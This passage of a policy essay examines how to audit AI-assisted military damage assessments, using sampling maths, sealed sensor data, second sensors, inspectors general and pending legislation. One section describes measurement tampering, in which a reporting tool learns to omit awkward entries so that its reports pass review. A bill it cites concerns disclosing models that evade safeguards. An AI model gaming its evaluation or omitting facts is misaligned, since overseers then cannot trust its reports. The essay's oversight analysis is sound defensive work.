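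Access to the underlying files seems to have helped. Most authors had submitted their code, and the AI reviewers could read it along with the text and data. One AI reviewer quoted a paper's code and reported a test showing that the code could crash on certain inputs, which the paper's text would not have revealed. The code also gave the reviewers evidence beyond the authors' own summary, as the raw video would for an auditor reviewing a damage report.

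The AI reviewers raised more incorrect points than the best human reviewers and sometimes lost track of material spread across many files. They could write at most five criticisms each, which may have raised their average by keeping out weaker points. Pairs of AI reviewers made overlapping criticisms 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for pairs of human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers would therefore produce fewer distinct criticisms than its size suggests, but adding one AI reviewer to several people would bring in issues that the people miss.

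The evidence from mathematics is less clear. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced corrections to a well-known set of difficult problems that expert mathematicians had written and checked. The June 2026 update corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42 percent). According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI's FrontierMath Audit Found Errors in 42% of Problems*, an AI-assisted audit found the errors, but Epoch's announcement does not explain how Epoch found them. Either way, the corrections show that a trusted answer key can contain many errors, so models that all "fail" on a problem may be right.

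### Reading images for hidden disease

Breast screening is probably the closest civilian counterpart to damage assessment, because specialists in both fields look for faint signs in many images. It also has unusually good ground truth, since a biopsy shows whether a suspicious spot is cancer, and some missed cancers become apparent before the next screening.

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent most examinations to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, and did 44 percent less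 reading with it. False alarms did not rise significantly.

Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier analysis that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The trial is good evidence that people with AI can find more cancers than two people without it, but it provides no evidence about AI working alone.

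In a separate Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the software acted as a third reader whose results the radiologists could not see. If it rated an examination as risky enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when both radiologists had passed it. The two radiologists and the software together did better than conventional reading. Because the software's results were hidden, they could not influence errors in the radiologists' own readings.

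Rereading the evidence cannot reveal every error. Radiologists in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reexamined the images of 46 women diagnosed with cancer after a clear screening. In 19 cases (41 percent), they still saw no sign of cancer. AI software marked the right place in 16 of the 46 cases and the wrong place in 11. Later diagnosis revealed all 46 cancers.

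### Where shared errors come from

Two AI checkers can make the same mistake because language models train on overlapping collections of public text, and a misconception common on the internet can end up in all of them. This is a likely reason that models from different companies make similar errors, but the studies measure the similarity without tracing its cause. Hossain and colleagues tested whether a common method of further training was responsible and found that it slightly reduced the correlation between errors in three small models. Until researchers know the cause, choosing a checker from a different supplier is a reasonable precaution, but its effect is uncertain.

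Checkers can also share an error because they read the same records, even if the models are completely different. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 misjudged strikes in the example came from wrong entries in a target database that every stage consults, like the old entry for the school in Minab. Both later stages repeat all 300. If each stage independently repeats each of the other 700 mistakes with a probability of 0.2, 28 of those survive, and 328 errors go uncaught instead of 40. Adding another equally independent model would reduce the total to about 306, but no number of models reading the same database could bring it below 300.

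Incomplete records cause similar trouble. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and some by deleting it, and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewing systems, including different versions and settings of the same models. The best system caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. If the systems had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them.

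All seven planted errors that went undetected were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported every measure and every excluded participant, and no system asked about it. He did not count false alarms or check every planted error by hand, and an AI model did the scoring, so the totals are approximate. In an earlier benchmark, models also struggled to identify missing passages, even when they had the complete document for comparison. Asking the same model three times did not find additional errors.

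A third possibility, more worrying for audits, is that a system may influence the record others use to judge it. AI researchers call this measurement tampering. A program that learns to score well on a measurement can do so by improving what people care about or by changing what the measurement picks up. Researchers study the problem in artificial tasks where they know the true outcome, and try to build detectors that distinguish a good result from a measurement that only makes the result look good. This work shows that tampering is possible, but not how often it occurs in military software.

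Tampering can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a command rates its drafting tool by how seldom reviewers send reports back, and the supplier uses those ratings to train the next version. Reports that leave out an awkward entry would come back less often, so the tool would learn to omit such entries. An audit model might then miss the omissions, as the reviewing systems missed Litvak's deletions. The report would also pass a check that every statement has a source, because it would contain nothing false.

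Replacing one of two AI checkers with a different model may help when both have learned the same mistakes. It will not help much when both rely on the same faulty record. Where a system shapes the record, the useful evidence is whatever that system cannot write to. People have long distorted records deliberately, as units in Vietnam did with the body count.

### From exam questions to damage reports

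The arithmetic and the distinction between a checker's accuracy and its chance of repeating an earlier mistake apply to any chain of checks, including a military one. Agreement between models has also been weaker evidence than it seems in enough different tasks that a commander should expect the same in damage assessment until tests show otherwise.

The error rates from these experiments do not carry over to military assessments. Most of the experiments on shared errors used language models answering written questions, while much damage assessment starts with computer-vision models reading satellite images or video. Models' errors on images could overlap more, because the same cloud or shadow can affect every model, or less, because infrared and radar images fail for different reasons. An opponent also tries to cause particular errors, for example with decoys, whereas legal questions are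 not written to cause errors in models.

The successes may not carry over fully to military assessments either. A scientist could read the formula that Bianchi's checker flagged and decide whether it was wrong, and a tissue test could show whether a suspicious mammogram was cancer. An analyst reviewing a flagged strike deep inside Iran may have no better evidence than the image that caused the disagreement, so more flags would not necessarily mean more corrected errors.

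A military could measure its own repeat rate on strikes where it has ground truth, but it would need many such strikes. If software misjudges 10 percent of strikes, a sample of 100 verified strikes contains only about ten mistakes. If the next checker repeats six of those ten, the true repeat rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent, and somewhere between 70 and 770 errors would go uncaught in the 10,000-strike example. With 1,000 verified strikes and 60 repeated mistakes out of 100, the range for the repeat rate narrows to between 50 and 70 percent, which leaves between about 250 and 490 errors uncaught.

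## Ways to keep an independent check

To test software against 1,000 verified strikes, somebody has to find out what happened at each site. Visits are the most direct way to do that, but in wartime they are the slowest and most dangerous. Easier options are to preserve the sensor data, run a second system, guarantee outsiders access to satellite images, or protect the staff and data of inspectors general.

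### How many sites to visit

Suppose that a fraction *p* of a campaign's damage assessments are wrong, and that outsiders visit *n* sites picked at random. Each visit has a chance of 1 − *p* of landing on a correct assessment, so all *n* visits do so with a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of assessments that are wrong | Chance that 60 visits find an error | Visits needed for a 95% chance |
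|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The total number of strikes hardly matters. Sixty visits reveal about as much about 13,000 strikes as about 2,000.

Finding an error is easier than measuring the error rate. If three of the 60 assessments are wrong, the true rate could be from 1 to 14 percent, and narrowing that to 3 to 7 percent would take about 450 visits. If all 60 are right, the error rate is probably below 5 percent, which could still mean up to about 650 mistakes in 13,000 strikes.

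A survey of 300 sites is feasible. NATO's team in Kosovo examined more than 400 sites in about a month. Five teams of four people, each visiting two sites a day, would finish 300 sites in 30 days. At an assumed $2,000 per person per day, the survey would cost $1.2 million. Even if guards, helicopters and bomb disposal multiplied that by ten, the total would be less than 0.02% of the $67 billion in extra money that the administration requested for the conflict with Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

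The surveyors would need weapons specialists, interpreters, someone to guarantee their safety, and the coordinates of every strike. They would also need to work for someone other than the command whose claims they were checking, such as GAO, the UN or an allied parliament.

### Chosen sites, missing wreckage and closed ground

The formula fails if the military picks the sites. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 assessments are wrong, and that the command removes 2,000 strikes from the list as too sensitive or too dangerous to visit. If 420 of the errors are among those, only 80 remain in the other 8,000, and the chance that 60 visits find at least one error drops from 95 to 45 percent. This can happen without dishonesty, because the strikes that a command is reluctant to show may be the ones with poor images, which its analysts were also most likely to misjudge. A simple remedy is for the command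 to hand over the full list before the checkers draw their sample, and for the checkers to report any site it then withholds as unresolved.

Missing wreckage weakens the result more gradually. If an army has towed away its vehicles or residents have cleared the rubble, visitors may recognize only half of the errors they see. At a 5 percent error rate, 60 visits would then have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one error, and restoring that chance to 95 percent would take 119 visits. Arriving before the evidence is removed would help more than sending more people.

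When the enemy holds the ground, the sites that checkers cannot reach can affect the error rate more than the ones they visit. Suppose checkers draw 60 sites, cannot reach 20 of them, and find no errors at the other 40. The 40 visits alone suggest that fewer than about 7 percent of assessments are wrong. But if the assessments of the unreachable sites were all wrong, the error rate in the sample would be 33 percent. The visits cannot rule that out, because strikes deep in enemy territory may be harder to assess. In Iran, outsiders could not have reached any of the 60 sites.

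Surveyors could also save on travel by visiting ten strikes in each of six towns, but errors cluster because one outdated map or careless unit can affect a whole town. If errors in the same town have a correlation of 0.2, the formula for panels of judges treats those 60 visits as about 21 independent ones, which would have only about a two-in-three chance of finding an error.

Even a perfect sample of the strike list misses anything not on the list, such as strikes nobody logged or the weapons sites in Iraq that planners didn't know about in 1991. To catch unlogged strikes, Khan and Gopal searched whole areas for bomb damage. A survey could do the same in a few randomly chosen squares of the map. Visiting a site also reveals little about what lies under a collapsed tunnel.

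### Sensor data sealed before processing

Visitors to a strike site cannot see what a camera recorded before the bomb fell, and earlier auditors sometimes found that records were gone. F-117 crews reused their tapes, and Pentagon officials said that the Afghan pay databases were destroyed during the withdrawal.

Sealing the data on arrival would let auditors check later that nobody had altered or deleted it. Software would copy each image, video or radar file to a separate archive before any model labels it. The software would then compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, and send it to an outside body such as GAO. If each hash also incorporates the previous one, deleting a file breaks the sequence. Years later, an auditor could recompute the hashes and confirm that the files are the ones that arrived. A hash reveals nothing about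 the image, so sending it to an outside body should not compromise secrecy.

Storage should be affordable. Video at five megabits per second takes up 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so 100 drones filming around the clock for 38 days would produce about 205 terabytes. At an assumed commercial price of $25 per terabyte per month, storing it would cost about $5,000 a month. Radar data and high-resolution images take up much more space, and classified storage costs more, but a hundred times that cost would be only about half a million dollars a month.

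Contracts may be a bigger obstacle. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with vendors didn't secure the rights to use it that way. An archive would need contracts that also let auditors and their software use the data.

The archive should also hold a record of what the software did. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that when the US was pressed about reports that AI-enabled strikes had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. An auditor who cannot tell which strikes involved a model cannot compare them with the others, which is the test needed for the Somalia data. A useful record would include the model's version, inputs and output, and the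 name of the person who approved the result.

The log of each AI-enabled decision should record how long the reviewer took, as well as who approved it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing, held by the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, also dealt with whether anyone can audit an AI system's advice afterwards. A log that shows only who clicked "approve" is weak evidence of human control. Kane and Chaudhry cite intelligence officials' goal of using Maven to make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour. That would leave three minutes per decision with 50 reviewers, or 18 seconds with five. With time stamps, an inspector general could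 check which figure was closer to the actual review time.

The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would partly achieve this. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the systems it covers would have to keep records of target selection data and logic. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a copy of the draft, also lists a "records retention requirement" and "derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs". If software had been required to trace its statements to their origin, reviewers in the Minab case could have seen that their confidence came from a single old entry. The "logic" will be harder to preserve for language models, because a model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it produced the answer. It is safer to keep the inputs and the exact model version so that an auditor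 can run the model again.

Sealed data would still miss anything the sensor did not record, such as a family asleep indoors. Also, if a model's detections determine where the drones look, the archive will contain few pictures of places the model wrongly ignored. Setting aside a small share of flights for randomly chosen areas would fill some of that gap, but commanders would resent losing those flying hours during a war.

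### A second system with other sensors

A second model that differs only in its developer adds little as a check, because leading models share more than half of their mistakes. A second model that uses different sensors is more likely to make its mistakes on different strikes. Radar, for example, works through cloud, and a plywood tank that looks real in a photograph may not reflect radar as a real tank would, unless the enemy adds metal to it.

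Suppose that optical software misjudges 1,000 of 10,000 strikes, and that a radar system is right 85 percent of the time and makes its mistakes independently. The two would disagree about 2,200 strikes, and the radar would be right in 850 of those cases and wrong in 1,350. At 20 minutes each, analysts could review the disagreements in about 730 hours, which two or three people could manage over a 38-day campaign. They would miss the 150 strikes that both systems misjudged. Real sensors would share more mistakes, because some sites are difficult for both.

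This check requires a second supplier, enough radar coverage, and analysts who judge each case where the two systems disagree before seeing either system's label. It would miss any mistake that both systems get from a shared source. For example, two sensors could both detect that a missile had hit the building in Minab without revealing that a database had wrongly listed the building as a naval facility.

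On 1 May the Pentagon expanded the number of companies cleared to supply AI for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, names them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They may not supply eight independent models, since Oracle, for example, is known for databases and cloud computing. The Senate draft has sections on adding alternative models to the Pentagon's generative AI platform and on competition in AI purchasing. Both would widen the Pentagon's choice, but somebody would still have to assign one company's model to check another's.

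Kane and Chaudhry propose that Congress pay universities and federally funded research centers to measure how accurately a model recognizes targets compared with human analysts, using classified data from real operations. These institutions would repeat the tests for every new version, try to make the model invent answers, and study how closely operators check the output when working at wartime speed. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute already do classified evaluations. New staff would take longer to start because getting a security clearance takes most of a year.

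The latest public figures support keeping an independent check. In 2024 evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects with 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Nobody outside the program can say whether the gap has since closed, and the Pentagon relies largely on its vendors' own tests. The figures also do not show how well analysts and software do together. If analysts miss 16 objects in 100 and the software misses 40, the number that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 16.

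Test centers would reveal average error rates, which a commander needs to know before trusting a system. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that an investigation of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). That would be hard to answer for software with an unknown error rate. But the centers would not establish what happened at a particular site.

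### Satellite images that outsiders can rely on

Commercial satellites are the only sensors in this list that people outside government can use themselves. Random sampling would make their images affordable. At $300 an image, photographing 60 sites before and after the strikes would cost $36,000, which a newspaper or a nonprofit could raise. An outside group without the secret strike list could sample the sites that a military has publicly claimed to have hit.

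A law could guarantee access after a fixed delay. The government could hold back images of a war zone for, say, 14 days, as Planet did in March. After that, companies would have to sell them to any customer unless the government issued a formal order naming the area, the reason and an end date. The law would also have to cover informal requests, because Planet says the government obtained this year's indefinite restriction by asking for it.

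The money involved is small, but Congress would have to pass the law against the Pentagon's wishes, and satellite companies would have to accept rules that might annoy their largest customer. The House Intelligence Committee has instead asked for a plan to regulate the industry more closely. Allied governments could buy images for a public archive, though the delays in the EU's Copernicus program show that these governments also respond to American requests.

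Congress may also find it harder to question the companies discreetly. *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter, reported in November on an executive order that instructs companies with federal contracts to tell the White House whenever Congress asks about their work. Satellite companies and Palantir are federal contractors, so if a committee asked one of them about withheld images or faulty labels, the administration it was investigating would presumably find out.

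Guaranteed access to images would reveal almost nothing about what happens inside buildings. The images would show that a warehouse had collapsed, but not what it held, who was inside, or whether the bunker below it still worked.

### Inspectors general with protected staff and data

Inspectors general can examine evidence that satellites can't capture, including the intelligence behind a strike and the messages between the officers who planned it. But the president can dismiss them, and the department they examine controls most of the evidence. Congress could give them fixed terms, allow dismissal only for stated causes, and set a minimum staff size by law, though whether it can limit the president's power to remove them is constitutionally contested. GAO, which answers to Congress, could do some of the work instead.

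Protecting the data matters as much as protecting the staff. SIGAR had the right to see existing records but still lost the district ratings, because the command stopped producing them. A useful rule would require a command to give Congress several months' notice before it drops a regularly reported figure, and to hand over the data behind it. Inspectors should also keep their own copies of important databases, so that the data survives if the originals are destroyed in a retreat.

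Twenty additional analysts at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, in a department that has asked for more than a trillion dollars. They would miss any error already in the records they receive, unless they also had the money and authority to visit sites. The public would still not see classified findings.

The Senate draft would do some of this. It would have the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, study whistleblower protections in the Pentagon and its use of nondisclosure agreements, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary. This matters because most of the public explanation of the Minab strike came from leaks. On civilian harm, the Pentagon has declined to write the compliance plan that its inspector general recommended, and the draft calls only for a progress report. Congress evidently could write that recommendation into law, since another section of the draft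 concerns carrying out the inspector general's recommendations on the welfare of military working dogs.

### Reading every record

Sampling is poor at finding rare disasters, and AI can help most here. Suppose five of 13,000 strikes hit a school or clinic. Visits to 300 randomly chosen sites would have only an 11 percent chance of including even one of the five. Software can check all 13,000 records against public sources that might have flagged the school in Minab. If four of the five sites left a trace in those sources, a good program could find those four in a day, while a survey team would probably never visit them.

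AI also makes checking possible for people who previously lacked the money or staff for it. Bellingcat's radar map of the war damage needed only free data. Five people with a language model can translate thousands of Persian or Arabic posts, match photographs to places and look for the same family name in several accounts, which used to take a large staff. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published by War on the Rocks, argues that human oversight in its present form cannot keep up with targeting at machine speed, and that allied governments should redesign it and use AI to improve it.

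The usual reply is that checking the same record more often adds no new evidence. Suppose that 650 of the 13,000 assessments are wrong, and that 400 of those errors leave a contradiction in the file, such as two conflicting dates. Software that reads every file might find all 400, but it would miss the other 250 however many models were used, because those files contain no inconsistency. Sixty random visits would find only about three errors, but on average one of them would be an error the software could not detect.

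The reply holds for closed records but not for programs that bring in outside evidence, such as a school's website. Whether AI strengthens a check therefore depends on what outside material the program can reach. On classified networks, that may be very little unless someone copies it in.

The two methods also work well together. Inspectors could visit the 200 sites that software ranks as most suspicious, plus 60 drawn at random from the rest. Most of the corrections would come from the flagged sites, but inspectors would need the random sample to estimate how much the software had missed.

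### Laws and proposals in 2025 and 2026

Congress has already tried to require better evaluation. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 provided for a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a committee to assign responsibility for overseeing it. Kane and Chaudhry report that by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. A presidential memorandum of 5 June required the military to deploy new models within a month. It also called for reliable and controllable AI, but neither assigned an office to ensure this nor funded the work.

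Pentagon policy already calls for a review of autonomous weapons, and the Senate draft of the new defense bill would write that review into law, with standards for testing. It would also create a central repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would be responsible for checking that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The repository would be useful only for failures that somebody notices, so it would miss a case where software marks a working missile site as destroyed and nobody looks again.

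The committee also asked for a briefing on the Pentagon's evaluation of real-time audit tools. Neither the committee's summary nor the draft's section titles mention testing damage assessments against ground truth.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would set reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of recognizing the problem as material. They would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The Senate draft has a section with nearly the same title as the bill. These reports would give the Pentagon evidence it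 cannot easily gather itself. But the companies would be reporting to their customer, and a supplier may never learn that its model misread a damage photograph on a classified network.

Other proposals deal with the decision to use force. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would ban autonomous weapons from killing without human authorization and prohibit using AI to surveil Americans or launch nuclear weapons (CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*). Two bills from June, Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* and Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, cover human judgment and the safe design of autonomous weapons. These rules could prevent some wrong strikes, but they would do little to help anyone identify a wrong strike afterwards.

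International rules have the same gap. In November the 128 countries in the UN's convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to "elaborate" an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. Banner and Backbone reports that the US had proposed five more years of work toward a nonbinding agreement. The talks concern weapons that can select and kill a target without a human making the final decision, so they don't cover software that assesses damage after a strike. The EU's AI Act, the most extensive AI law in force, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

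It is uncertain how much of the American bill will survive. The House committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 and the Senate committee by 18 to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). But on 30 June the House rejected the rules for debating the bill by 224 votes to 198. In late November the leaders of the two committees were still negotiating a final text, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. If the bill has not passed by then, it lapses and the new Congress would have to start again.

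Congress could also attach consequences to its deadlines. One section of the Senate draft limits the Air Force secretary's travel money until the committee receives a briefing on a laboratory project. Congress could set a similar limit until the Pentagon sets up the evaluation team it still lacks, or until a first survey of 60 strikes is finished.
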